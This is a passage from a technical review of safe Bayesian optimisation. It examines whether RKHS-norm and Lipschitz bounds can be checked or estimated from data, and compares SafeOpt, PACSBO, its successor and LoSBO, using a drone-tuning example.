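A guess at B has the same weakness. If SafeOpt gets stuck, the engineer can't tell whether B is too large or the seed is too close to the threshold. Nor does a smooth run show that B is large enough. With B = 2.5 on the worst of the 100 functions, for example, 87 per cent of the runs finished without an unsafe trial.

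## Can data show that a smoothness assumption holds?

Measurements can show that a proposed value of B or L is too small, but no finite number of them can show that it is large enough, because f could be different between the measured settings without changing any reading. An engineer who cannot derive a bound from what she knows about the machine therefore cannot establish one from measurements alone.

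### A dip between two samples

Suppose an engineer measures a drone's score f without noise at controller gains spaced 0.1 apart. Neighbouring scores never differ by more than 0.1, so she sets L = 1. But f could also have a V-shaped dip between 0.3 and 0.4 that is 0.5 deep at 0.35 and vanishes at both ends. The sides of the dip have a slope of 0.5/0.05 = 10, yet every measurement would be the same. If the scores at 0.3 and 0.4 are both 0.3 and the drone crashes when its score is below 0, it flies at both gains and crashes at 0.35. SafeOpt with L = 1 would certify 0.35 as safe, because its lower bound on the score there is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25.

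With samples every 0.01, the same dip would need a slope of 100. The denser sampling helps only an engineer who already trusts some value of L. If L = 10 is valid, a dip between two equal scores 0.01 apart can be at most 0.05 deep. Without a value for L, the depth has no limit. Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that, for any proposed bound on f at an unmeasured setting, some function fits all the data and violates the bound by any chosen amount. Assuming that f is Lipschitz continuous without specifying the constant therefore gives no bound on f at that setting.

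Two exact scores refute a value of L if they differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.02, the difference must exceed that product by more than 0.04. If no pair refutes L, some function with constant L fits all the readings to within their error, which is all the engineer can conclude. *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014), a paper on building controllers from data, calls an assumption "validated" in this situation, although it also notes that the only available check is to look for a contradiction. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (2025) follows the philosopher Karl Popper and calls such a hypothesis "merely unfalsified", which is more accurate.

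### The unseen part of the norm

The same limit applies to the RKHS norm, where it can be written as an equation. Suppose the engineer has exact scores f(x₁), …, f(xₜ). Let s = Σᵢ aᵢ k(·, xᵢ) be the weighted sum of kernel functions at the measured settings that passes through all the scores.

1. Let g be any function in the RKHS that is zero at every measured setting. The inner product of g with a bump k(·, xᵢ) is g(xᵢ), so the inner product of g with s is Σᵢ aᵢ g(xᵢ) = 0. In other words, s is orthogonal to every function that vanishes at the data.
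2. The remainder f − s vanishes at the data, so it is orthogonal to s.
3. Pythagoras' theorem then gives ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖².

The engineer can compute ‖s‖² from the kernel and the scores, but not ‖f − s‖², which depends on f at settings she has not measured. Since s has the smallest norm of all the functions that fit the data, ‖s‖ is only a lower bound on ‖f‖.

The split also gives an error bound, which Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) use in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*:

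|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) · √(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²).

P is the power function, the GP's standard deviation σ computed with λ = 0. The proof applies the earlier bias bound to f − s, which is zero at every measured setting and has a norm equal to the square root on the right-hand side.

P(x) depends on the kernel and the measured settings, and ‖s‖ also depends on the scores. The only unknown on the right-hand side is ‖f‖. Replacing it with B gives a valid bound if B is at least ‖f‖.

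With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1, a safety threshold of 0, and exact scores of 1 at gains 0 and 1, the smallest-norm function s that fits both scores has norm 1.12. At a gain of 0.5, s is 1.10 and P is 0.17. If the norm bound B is 2, the score there must be at least 0.81, but if B is 10, it could be as low as −0.64. A function of norm 6.4 fits both scores and just touches the threshold at 0.5, and functions with larger norms can fall below it, so the two scores alone don't determine whether that gain is safe.

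Suppose she measures at 0.5 and gets exactly 1.10. The computable norm stays at 1.12, but a dip to 0 at 0.25 would now require a norm of about 58. Further data thus raise the norm that a hidden dip requires, but they do not show whether f's norm is that large.

### What a large or growing norm shows

If ‖s‖ exceeds B, B is too small. For the same kernel, two exact scores that differ by 2 at gains a fifth of a length scale apart imply a norm of at least 10. They rule out B = 5 even if both gains are safe. A new exact score at a setting z raises ‖s‖² by (f(z) − s(z))² / P(z)², so a score counts most against B when it is far from s and P is small there.

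Noise weakens this test, because a function that passes through noisy readings has to reproduce the noise. If f is zero everywhere and noise makes two readings differ by 0.2 at gains 0.02 length scales apart, any function that fits both readings exactly has a norm of at least about 10. With bounded noise, the engineer should instead find the smallest norm among all functions that pass within the noise bound of every reading. If even that exceeds B, at least one of her kernel, B and noise bound is wrong, but the test can't show which. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) uses a similar method for random samples. It finds the smallest value of a quantity over all distributions in a confidence region around the sample, which gives a lower confidence bound on the true value, but for roughness there is no matching upper bound.

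The growth of the interpolant's norm ‖s‖ as scores are added is also evidence about the kernel. Wenzel and colleagues recall that f lies in the RKHS exactly when the norms of all its interpolants stay below some fixed number. The bump with length scale 0.25 from the section on wrong kernels lies outside the RKHS for length scale 1. With evenly spaced exact scores between −1 and 1, its interpolant has a norm of 1.7 for three scores, 16 for five and, as reported earlier, more than 600 for nine. These norms would give an engineer good reason to reject the kernel, though no finite list can prove that the norms grow without bound.

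A norm that levels off is weaker evidence. Scharnhorst and colleagues built a function from 25 squared-exponential bumps and sampled it at random settings. After about 40 samples, ‖s‖ had nearly reached the function's full norm, and samples at the peaks and valleys alone gave over 90 per cent of it. This is encouraging for functions of that kind, but a narrow dip between the samples would not change the curve of norms, and the researchers state that the method offers no hard guarantee. Methods that estimate ‖f‖ from data, such as the one in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), must therefore add an allowance for the part of the norm that the samples miss.

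### Can a band adapt to the true smoothness?

One might still hope that, with many noisy readings, an algorithm could estimate how smooth f appears to be and choose the width of its band to match. The band would be narrow for smooth functions, wide for rough ones and valid for both.

Low (1997) proved in *On nonparametric confidence intervals* that, for classes of functions defined by bounds on their derivatives, an interval that keeps its coverage for every function in the class cannot shrink at a faster rate when the true function happens to be smoother. Hoffmann and Nickl (2011) study bands for the whole function in *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* and call a band "honest" if a single sample size is enough for coverage of every function in the class. They estimate a probability density from random draws, but the same conclusion holds for noisy measurements of a function. Ignoring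 logarithms, halving the width of the best band takes about 5.7 times as much data if the function is known to have two bounded derivatives, and 8 times as much if it is known to have only one. An honest band for all functions with one bounded derivative must shrink at the slower rate even when the true function has two.

Hoffmann and Nickl's proof is a statistical version of the hidden dip. They start from a flat function f₀ and make many copies of it, each with one narrow wiggle at a different place. The wiggles make the copies too rough for the smooth class but are so small that noise hides them, so no test can reliably distinguish f₀ from the copies. Suppose that an honest band also adapts, so that under f₀ it is narrower than the height of a wiggle. Someone could then test for a wiggle by checking whether the band contains one of the copies.

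- If f₀ is true, the band usually contains f₀ and is too narrow to contain any copy as well, so the test is usually right.
- If one of the copies is true, the band usually contains it, because the band is honest, so the test is usually right again.

But no such test exists, so neither does the band.

They also prove that even when the number of derivatives is known, the data cannot give a reliable estimate of the bound B on their size without further assumptions, and that any honest band must widen as a power of B.

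The impossibility disappears if the engineer gives up honesty. Hoffmann and Nickl construct an adaptive band that eventually covers each fixed function f in the class. The amount of data needed depends on f, so the result gives no assurance after 30 flights. Some adaptation is also possible for confidence regions that limit only the average squared error, but an estimate with a small average error can still be wrong enough at one gain to crash the drone.

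### The conditions that make adaptation possible

Adaptive bands exist if one excludes certain functions. Hoffmann and Nickl show that, when B is known, these are exactly the rough functions that lie too close to a smooth one for a test to tell them apart. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) confirms that some functions must be excluded even when B is known.

The best-known condition of this kind is self-similarity, which Giné and Nickl (2010) introduced in *Confidence bands in density estimation*. They approximate f at a scale that halves with each step j. If f has smoothness t, the largest error at step j is at most b₂2^(−jt), for some constant b₂. Self-similarity requires that this error also be at least b₁2^(−jt) at every fine scale, for some positive constant b₁. A function that meets this condition cannot look very smooth at the scales the data resolve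 and turn rough at finer ones, so the data give a fair indication of how smooth it is.

The argument for the condition is that it excludes few functions. Giné and Nickl show that the excluded set is "nowhere dense", which means it is small in a topological sense, and Hoffmann and Nickl show that a natural random prior gives the excluded functions almost no probability. Giné and Nickl still advise against using their bands in practice without thoroughly studying how they behave in finite samples.

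Although the exceptions form a topologically small set, that set can still contain the function being certified. An engineer most needs to be warned about functions like a score that varies gently over most gains but drops sharply in a narrow range, perhaps because the drone's frame resonates there.

Self-similarity also requires a constant, ε, which *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* (Armstrong, 2018) defines as essentially the ratio of the lower error limit to the upper one. Armstrong proves that any adaptive band must be wider by a factor proportional to ε^(−1/(2γ+1)), where γ is the smoothness of f, and that ε cannot be determined from the data. With γ = 1, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the band about 2.2 times wider. The resulting band is roughly what one would get by knowing the smoothness class and replacing B with B/ε. The engineer must therefore state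 how much rougher f may be at scales she cannot see than at those she can, instead of stating how rough f is.

Bayesian methods that choose the smoothness of the prior by maximum likelihood have the same problem. In *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013) represent a function by a list of coefficients, ordered from low to high frequency. They construct functions whose lists contain long runs of zeros, which they call "inconvenient truths". If noise hides all the coefficients after such a run, the method overestimates the smoothness of f and produces a credible region that is too small. For these functions, the probability that the region contains f falls towards zero along a sequence of growing sample sizes.

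Szabó and colleagues recover valid coverage for functions with a "polished tail", meaning that the sum of the squared coefficients from any point in the list onwards is at most a fixed multiple of the sum over the block starting at that point. This condition is weaker than self-similarity, but it also concerns coefficients that the data do not show. They write that such uncertainty regions "necessarily extrapolate into aspects of the truth that are not visible in the data".

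Low found an exception for some classes of functions defined by shape. If the engineer knows that the score only falls as the gain rises, every score between two samples is at least as high as the one on the right, so she needs neither L nor B for those gains. As with smoothness, though, data can only refute monotonicity, not confirm it. Monotonicity also gives no lower limit on the score at gains above the highest one she has tried, where safe exploration has to go next.

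### When the informative samples are forbidden

When safety is not a concern, an engineer who doubts the norm bound B can sample more densely where the doubt is greatest. Wenzel and colleagues assume they can sample the whole range safely and without noise, and leave restricted access to future work. SafeOpt can sample only points it has already certified as safe, but much of a function's norm may come from valleys below the safety threshold, where the algorithm cannot sample.

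Suppose the score f is a bump of height 1.5 at gain 0 minus a bump of height 8 at gain 3, both with length scale 1, and the safety threshold is 0. Gains up to 0.94 are safe, and the norm of f is 8.1. Exact scores at gains −1, 0 and 0.9 give a computable norm of only 1.8. A flight at gain 3 would raise the computable norm to 8.1, but that flight would crash the drone.

For Matérn kernels, even infinitely many exact readings in the safe region would not show that the smoothness assumption holds. The RKHS of a Matérn kernel contains functions that are zero throughout that region and dip outside it, so adding one changes none of the readings. The squared-exponential RKHS has no such functions, because all its members are analytic, but noise and a finite number of flights remove most of that advantage.

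Checking the computable norm against B after every flight is still worthwhile, because it needs no extra flights and two safe scores that differ too sharply can reveal a bad bound before a crash. But if the norm bound fails just beyond the edge of the safe region, the first reading to contradict it can come from a crash.

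## Can the RKHS norm be estimated well enough to certify safety?

Since the interpolant's norm ‖s‖ is only a lower bound on ‖f‖, every method that estimates the norm from data has to add an amount for the part of f that the data don't reveal. The methods get this amount in different ways, but each replaces the assumption about B with an assumption about something else.

### Why engineering knowledge gives no number

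In 2024 Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm, looking for one that an engineer could evaluate in practice. Some work for any kernel and describe the norm as the solution of an optimisation problem over finite sets of settings. These require exact values of f, and in general a computer can extract only lower bounds from them. Others expand f in the kernel's eigenfunctions, or in frequencies if the kernel depends only on the difference between two settings. In the frequency version, the squared norm can be interpreted as an energy that weights high frequencies far more heavily than low ones.

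The RKHS norm rises too steeply with frequency for an engineer to put a number on it. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1, a ripple that repeats every 1.26 length scales adds about 500 times as much to the norm as a slow oscillation of the same height. A ripple of height 0.01 would be invisible in noisy flight data but could add as much to the norm as a slow oscillation of height 5.

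The exponential kernel with a single parameter is an exception. On the range from a to b, its norm is

‖f‖² = ½ ( f(a)² + f(b)² ) + ½ ∫ₐᵇ ( ℓ f'(x)² + f(x)²/ℓ ) dx,

so limits on the size and slope of f give a limit on the norm. Suppose that ℓ = 1, that the range is one length scale long, and that the score stays between −2 and 2 with a slope of at most 10. Then B = 7.5 is valid. But an engineer who knows the slope limit has little use for B. From a known score of 1.5 and a threshold of 0, this B certifies gains within 0.02 of the seed, while the Lipschitz rule with L = 10 certifies gains within 0.15. For smoother kernels or more parameters, the norm also involves higher derivatives, about which engineers know even less.

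Most users of kernel methods never need to know the value of the RKHS norm, because their algorithms don't use it and statisticians can prove how fast a method learns just from the norm being finite. But SafeOpt needs a numerical bound B on the norm before the first trial. Fiedler and colleagues point out that an engineer can't just pick a very cautious B, because the run might get stuck and nobody has a sense of which numbers would count as cautious.

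### When data can shrink a norm bound

Data can tighten a norm bound if the unknown has finitely many dimensions. Suder and Laber (2025), in *Empirical Bound Information-Directed Sampling for Norm-Agnostic Bandits*, study problems in which each option's reward is a weighted sum of its d known features plus noise, so the norm is the length of the vector of d unknown weights. Their algorithm starts with a valid but very loose bound B and switches to the length of the estimated vector plus a margin whenever that sum is smaller. The margin is the width of the confidence region divided by the square root of an eigenvalue that measures how well the data cover the least explored direction.

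In a kernel space, the same formula would never return a margin below B. The space has infinitely many directions, so any finite number of trials leaves some of them unprobed. The eigenvalue then stays at its starting value, which keeps the margin at or above B. On a finite grid the number of directions is finite, but probing all of them would mean flying every gain, including those that crash the drone.

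### Extrapolating the interpolant's norm

The interpolant's norm grows as samples accumulate, and one can try to guess where it will level off. Wenzel and colleagues credit this idea to *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues, 2020), which gives no systematic procedure for it. That paper's safety theorems, which concern exploration of a partly unknown control system, assume that the norm bound B is given.

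Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, turned the idea into an algorithm called ALKIA-X. Model predictive control (MPC) chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem, which is often too slow for fast machines. ALKIA-X solves many of these problems in advance and replaces the controller with an interpolant of the answers. Here f is the rule the controller follows, so a computer can evaluate it anywhere, without noise or danger. The team designs the controller to tolerate small errors in its actions, so a sufficiently accurate interpolant keeps the controller's safety guarantees. They need ‖f‖ to prove that the interpolant is accurate enough.

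ALKIA-X evaluates f at evenly spaced points and assumes that the interpolant's norm rises along an exponential curve. Tokmak and colleagues call this step heuristic, so the method's accuracy guarantee depends on a curve they assumed but did not derive. The practical gain is large, since after 9 hours of preparation for a simulated chemical reactor, the approximate controller computed each action in under 50 microseconds.

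Wenzel and colleagues replaced the postulated curve with a theorem in May 2026. Their result covers Matérn kernels and others that generate the same kind of function space. Let h be the largest distance from any point of the range to its nearest sample. If f is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires, the norm of the unseen part f − s shrinks like a power of h, and the power reveals how smooth f is. Since ‖s‖² = ‖f‖² − ‖f − s‖², the computable norm should follow the curve

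‖s‖² ≈ c − c' h^β.

The first of their two algorithms computes ‖s‖² on finer and finer grids, fits c, c' and β to the results, and returns √c, the fitted limit of ‖s‖ as the grid spacing goes to zero.

By the formula above, f(x) = x on the range from −1 to 1 has a norm of 1.528 under an exponential kernel of length scale 1. With 10, 20 and 40 evenly spaced samples, excluding the endpoints, the interpolant's norm is 1.397, 1.462 and 1.495. A curve through the three squared norms has β = 0.95 and gives a norm of 1.529 at h = 0, so the extrapolation removes nearly all of the remaining error.

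The second algorithm aims at an upper bound. It measures how far the interpolant moves, in norm, from each grid to the next finer one. It then fits a power law to these steps and adds up the infinite series of steps still to come. Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms on functions whose norms they could calculate, using up to 513 samples for one parameter. Three of their results are:

| Function on [−1, 1] | Kernel | First algorithm | Second algorithm | True norm |
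|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 1.59172 | 1.59188 | 1.59164 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 | 4.49880 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 64.73 | 65.03 | 64.69 |

The estimates are very close. The team writes that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound, but its estimate in the middle row is 0.00007 too low. The error is harmlessly small, and a one per cent margin would have covered it, but it confirms that the algorithm's output is an estimate and not a bound.

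The team also returned to the chemical reactor, whose controller has two inputs. The first algorithm estimated the norm of the control rule as 45.96. Using that norm, they computed the error bound for an interpolant built from only 50 random samples and found no violation on a 100 by 100 grid. The test supports the estimate only weakly, because for a typical function the error bound would also hold with a norm well below the true one.

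The theorem describes what happens as h approaches zero, whereas the algorithms fit a curve to finitely many grids. Wenzel and colleagues compare this to using the central limit theorem on a finite sample. Suppose that f(x) = x in the example also has a V-shaped dip at 0 that is 0.5 deep and 0.04 wide. The dip falls between the samples on all three grids, so the estimate is still 1.529, but the true norm is now 3.85. The function is still smooth enough for the theorem to apply, but the power law would appear only on finer grids.

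For a control rule that runs on a computer, a finer grid can improve the norm estimate. An engineer with a drone cannot do this, because her readings are noisy and come only from the safe part of the range, and she could not collect as many samples as the team, which used up to 6,561 for two parameters. The method also excludes the squared-exponential kernel, for which no equally sharp theorem exists.

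### Drawing random functions through the data

Estimators built for SafeOpt have to work with a handful of noisy readings from the safe region. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, fill the gaps between the readings with random functions. Their algorithm recalculates B in every round:

1. A neural network guesses ‖f‖ from the norm of the GP's prediction and from how densely the run has sampled so far. The team trains it beforehand on runs of SafeOpt with artificial functions of known norm.
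2. The computer draws thousands of random functions, each a sum of 100 kernel bumps. It centres the first bumps on the tried settings and weights them so that the function passes through the readings, up to noise. The other bumps get random positions and random weights between −1 and 1.
3. The algorithm accepts the guess if it is at least the average norm of the random functions plus a margin. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many independent draws can stray from its expected value. If the guess is too low, the computer draws more functions, and in the end multiplies the guess by a safety factor.

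The proof requires that ‖f‖ be no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. In an example with a true norm of 1, the guess had to be at least 5.71 after 5 samples, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

The theorem's probability covers only the computer's random draws. An engineer can make the margin as small as they like by drawing more random functions, without flying the machine again, so the margin can't contain information about the machine. Only the premise connects the random functions to f.

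If the readings are exact, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared norm of each random function is ‖s‖² plus the squared norm of its unseen part. The second term depends on the kernel, the tried settings and the random bumps, but not on the readings. The method therefore replaces the unseen part of f with that of a randomly generated function. Before any data are collected, a sum of 100 bumps with random weights between −1 and 1 has a norm of about 5.8, and a sum of 500 bumps has a norm of about 13. So much of what B used to set now depends on the number of bumps and the cap on their weights.

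Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate the premise, especially if the true norm is very large, the samples are few and the cap is small. They tested a function of norm 2 with the cap lowered to 0.04. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 tried unsafe settings, while PACSBO stayed safe. But random functions with such small weights have norms far below 2, so the check in step 3 gave no protection, and the neural network's guess kept the run safe.

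### Treating f as one more draw

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, a 2025 successor from the same group, includes a proof of safety for the whole algorithm. It also replaces the average norm with a high value among the random norms. The algorithm draws 1,000 random functions through the data, sorts them by norm and discards those with the largest norms. A result from the scenario approach, a method for optimising under uncertainty by sampling, determines how many it may discard. With the paper's settings that is about 78, so B is roughly the 922nd smallest norm. The neural network now only sets a lower limit on B.

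If ‖f‖ is itself a draw from the same distribution as the random norms, the 1,001 norms are equally likely to come in any order, so ‖f‖ exceeds the 922nd random norm about 8 per cent of the time. The theorem rounds this up to 10 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence that the computer's draws were not unusual. Combined with δ = 0.01 for the noise, the safety guarantee is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. An engineer who takes δ = 0.01 as the total risk would underestimate it by a factor of about eleven.

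The method depends entirely on the assumption that ‖f‖ and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from one distribution. The team concedes that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced f, that the random functions impose a prior, and that "we essentially are in the Bayesian setting". They reply that assuming a tight B also restricts which functions are possible, and that their method at least lets the data change the bound.

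The reply is partly right, since the estimate uses ‖s‖ and a fixed B ignores it. But the new guarantee holds only on average over a population of functions, so the 10 per cent of cases that fail may all involve functions with narrow cliffs. Unless the engineer has records from similar machines, the bump settings determine that population.

The step from one round to a whole run also has a gap. In the proof, B is the smaller of the old and new estimates in every round, so it can never rise. The smallest of 30 estimates is too low if any one of them is, so the chance of an underestimate can grow with each round, and the proof does not account for this. The printed algorithm instead keeps the larger estimate, which is safe, but it starts from infinity, so following it literally would never give a finite B. Dividing the 10 per cent among the rounds would close the gap but make B larger.

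The team tested the estimator on 200 generated functions with norms between 1 and 10, sampling each at random settings. The estimator underestimated the norm for 2 of them, well within the 10 per cent allowed. However, the test functions were sums of randomly placed bumps, like the random functions used to estimate their norms, so the premise was close to true by construction. Sums of bumps are also lenient test functions, as the coverage tests with a wrong kernel showed.

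The team then compared the algorithm with SafeOpt on a function of norm 5. SafeOpt with B = 1 tried unsafe settings, and SafeOpt with B = 25 explored too cautiously to find the optimum in the available trials. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. With 500 bumps, the random functions have a typical starting norm of about 13, which happens to be a reasonable guess for this function. A function of norm 100 with most of its roughness between the samples would have been a harder test.

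### Local norms

A single B has to bound the norm of f over the whole range, including the unsafe region, where f is often roughest and the algorithm will never go. The 2025 paper gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. The state shrinks toward zero when a = 0.9999 and grows without limit when a = 1.0001, so a tiny change in a tuning parameter can ruin the score. A B large enough to allow for this steep change makes the band needlessly wide everywhere else.

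Both of the group's algorithms therefore also estimate the norm of f on smaller regions. PACSBO uses the region spanned by the samples, that region enlarged by 10 per cent, and the whole range. Its successor places several cubes of increasing size around every sample, computes a B and a safe set for each cube, and tries the most uncertain candidate. The cubes also allow a finer grid inside each one, which helps when there are many parameters. In simulations, the successor adjusted up to eight parameters of a walking robot's controller and safely improved its score, whereas SafeOpt on a coarse grid made little progress.

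A local norm can be much smaller than the norm over the whole range. Suppose the score is 1 for gains from 0 to 1, then drops to −1 by a gain of 1.1 and stays there up to a gain of 2. With an exponential kernel of length scale 1, the norm is 4.7 over the whole range but only 1.2 over gains from 0 to 1.

With a squared-exponential kernel, using local RKHS norms has no theoretical benefit. The local norm of f on a region is the smallest norm of any RKHS function that agrees with f there. Functions in this RKHS are analytic, so no other function in it agrees with f on an interval, and the local norm equals the global one. The group's experiments mostly use a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5, for which the local norm can be much smaller.

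A local norm is also hardest to estimate where exploration depends on it. In the example, a cube centred on a gain of 0.95 contains the start of the cliff, but all the safe samples in it equal 1, so nothing in the data suggests a large norm. Each cube also adds another chance of underestimating the norm. By round 30, with three cubes per sample, the algorithm chooses among 91 estimates of B, but the theorem's guarantee applies only to each estimate separately.

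The group also ran both algorithms on a real Furuta pendulum, tuning two entries of the controller that keeps the rod upright. PACSBO ran 15 trials and its successor ran 30, all without a failure, and the successor improved the controller considerably. This shows that the method can run on hardware without a guess at B and still make progress, which SafeOpt with a cautious B often can't. But so few trials are weak evidence of safety, just as the drone's 30 flights were.

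### A norm that measures energy

Noisy data do give a proven upper bound on the norm for one family of functions, the band-limited functions, which contain no frequencies above some limit η. These functions form an RKHS called a Paley-Wiener space, whose kernel for one parameter is sin(η(x − x'))/(π(x − x')). The squared norm in this space is the energy ∫ f(x)² dx. It contains no derivatives because the limit η already rules out fast ripples. A narrow dip between data points therefore cannot make the norm enormous, and one can estimate the energy by averaging.

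Csáji and Horváth (2025), in *Derandomizing Simultaneous Confidence Regions for Band-Limited Functions by Improved Norm Bounds*, refine a method that they have developed since 2022. It draws the settings at random from a known density p. If the readings were exact, the average of f(x)²/p(x) over the samples would approach the energy. Since they are noisy, the method proceeds in three steps:

1. It constructs a region that contains the true scores at the sampled settings with high probability.
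2. It finds the largest average of f(x)²/p(x) that any scores in this region allow, and adds ϱ√(ln(1/α)/(2n)) for n samples. Here α is the chance of failure allowed for this step and ϱ is an upper limit on f(x)²/p(x).
3. It accepts a value for the score at a new setting if some function within the resulting norm bound takes that value and also fits the data.

With ϱ = 1 and α = 0.05, the addition to the squared norm is 0.17 for 50 samples and 0.05 for 500. Csáji and Horváth shrink it further, with a randomised inequality for small samples and one that uses the observed variance for large samples. They also run the method on many random subsets of the data and combine the bands by majority vote. On functions no higher than 1, with 100 readings and 20 in each subset, this cut the band's average width from 0.79 to 0.37.

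The guarantee is frequentist in f and does not require normal noise, so it is closer to what SafeOpt needs than any guarantee from a random-function method. It assumes that the samples are independent, that the engineer knows their density, that the noise has mean zero and does not depend on the setting, and that she knows valid values of η and ϱ. The frequency limit η serves as the smoothness assumption. If f contains frequencies above η, the norm bound doesn't limit them. If η is too high, the confidence band widens, since a function of norm 1 can reach a height of √(η/π).

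The limit ϱ bounds the height of f relative to the density, and an engineer may well know such a bound. The sampling rule is harder to meet in safe exploration. SafeOpt chooses each setting based on earlier readings, whereas this method needs independent draws from a density that is positive everywhere. A drone testing controller gains drawn this way would eventually try some that make it crash.

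## Is a Lipschitz bound a safer thing to assume?

Methods that estimate B still use the RKHS norm in their safety rule. Fiedler and colleagues removed it in a 2024 paper, arguing that safety should depend only on assumptions an engineer can interpret and judge. Their method, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), certifies settings as safe using a Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the size of the noise.

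### The rule and its proof

Suppose that the last trial, at setting x, returned the reading y. LoSBO certifies a new setting x' if

y − E − L · d(x, x') ≥ h.

Settings keep their certificates, as in SafeOpt. The safety proof is SafeOpt's induction over the rounds, with the noise limit in place of the confidence band:

1. The noise is at most E, so f(x) is at least y − E.
2. By the Lipschitz premise, f(x') is at least f(x) − L · d(x, x'), which is at least y − E − L · d(x, x'). The rule makes this at least h.

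No step involves probability, so if L, E and the seed set are right, every run is safe, not just a fraction 1 − δ of them.

In the earlier single-gain example, h = 0, L = 2, and the first flight, at gain 0, returned 1.5. If the noise never exceeds 0.1, LoSBO certifies every gain within (1.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.7 of the seed. If a second flight at gain 0.7 then returns 0.9, LoSBO certifies gains up to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1.

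The table compares four rules after that first flight, on the same grid with spacing 0.1. Berkenkamp and colleagues' version of SafeOpt drops L and uses each gain's own band to decide whether that gain is safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* keeps the original rule but replaces L · d(x, x') with a distance computed from the kernel, which is explained below.

| Rule | Premises besides the seed set | Safe if the premises hold | Largest certified gain |
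|---|---|---|---|
| Original SafeOpt | k, B, R and L | with probability 1 − δ | 0.4 |
| SafeOpt without L | k, B and R | with probability 1 − δ | 0.2 |
| SafeOpt with the kernel distance | k, B and R | with probability 1 − δ | 0.5 |
| LoSBO | L and E | always | 0.7 |

LoSBO uses the GP only to choose which certified setting to try next, so neither a wrong kernel nor a small β can make a run unsafe. The engineer can tune β and refit the kernel between flights. Even a bad fit, like the infinite length scale from two flat readings, could only lead to a poor choice of the next flight.

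*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the rule to several safety functions, each with its own L and E, and the proof still holds.

### LoSBO in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO with β = 2 on the 100 functions of norm 10 that they had used to test SafeOpt. In a million runs it never tried an unsafe setting, and it failed to start in only 0.018 per cent of them. Its final performance was 90.90 per cent. SafeOpt with the true norm reached 82.45 per cent and failed to start in 30 per cent of runs.

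The difference in starting comes from the size of the margins. The noise stayed within 0.01 and the team set E to 0.02, so a single reading gave a lower bound at most 0.03 below the true score. SafeOpt, given the true norm, still had a lower bound about 0.23 below its prediction after 20 trials at the seed.

The team set L by computing the steepest slope of each test function and adding 10 per cent. The theorem rules out violations when L is valid, so the absence of violations is not evidence that engineers can supply a valid L. SafeOpt received the same L and the correct kernel and norm, so the performance comparison is fair.

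In the team's tests, a wrong length scale did not affect LoSBO's guarantee. But when the length scale was too short, LoSBO found poorer settings, as SafeOpt did, because it still relies on the GP to search well.

The team set E to twice the noise limit to avoid false alarms. Suppose the noise stays within 0.1. With E = 0.1, LoSBO may certify a gain whose true score is exactly h, and a flight with that gain can return a reading below h. This would look like a violation, and the engineer might stop the experiment. With E = 0.2, every newly certified gain has a true score of at least h + 0.1, so no reading from it falls below h.

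### How the two premises are related

An RKHS norm bound limits how much f can change between two settings. By the defining property of an RKHS, f(x) − f(x') is the inner product of f with k(·, x) − k(·, x'), so

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ B · d_k(x, x'), where d_k(x, x') = √( k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x') ).

*Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) calls d_k the kernel metric and describes the result as folklore. The result means that the RKHS norm of f is a Lipschitz constant for f with respect to d_k. For the squared-exponential kernel, d_k is at most d(x, x')/ℓ, which gives the L = B/ℓ used earlier.

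Not every kernel gives an ordinary Lipschitz constant. Fiedler points out that a Lipschitz continuous kernel does not by itself make the functions in its RKHS Lipschitz continuous. With the exponential kernel of length scale 1 and an RKHS norm bound of B = 2, a score can change by 0.28 between gains 0.01 apart, a slope of 28. Between gains 0.0001 apart the slope can reach 283, and it keeps growing as the gap shrinks.

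For smooth kernels, an RKHS norm bound is a stronger assumption than a Lipschitz bound, because it implies a Lipschitz bound but no Lipschitz bound implies it. For example, a score capped at 2 can have a small Lipschitz constant but lies outside every squared-exponential RKHS.

The norm bound is the stronger assumption, so it lets the algorithm infer more from the same readings. In the earlier example, with a length scale of 1 and exact scores of 1 at gains 0 and 1, B = 2 implies that the score at 0.5 is at least 0.81. The slope limit that follows from it, L = 2, implies only that the score there is at least 0. The norm bound also helps beyond the last reading. With exact scores of 1 at −0.5 and 0, the algorithm can certify gains up to about 0.65 using B = 2, but only up to 0.5 using L = 2.

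This advantage can disappear in practice, because an engineer may know directly that L is much smaller than B/ℓ. With B = 10 and a length scale of 1, the implied limit on L is 10, even if the true score never changes faster than 2. SafeOpt's band also adds width for noise and adaptive choices, which LoSBO does not do.

### The older tradition in control

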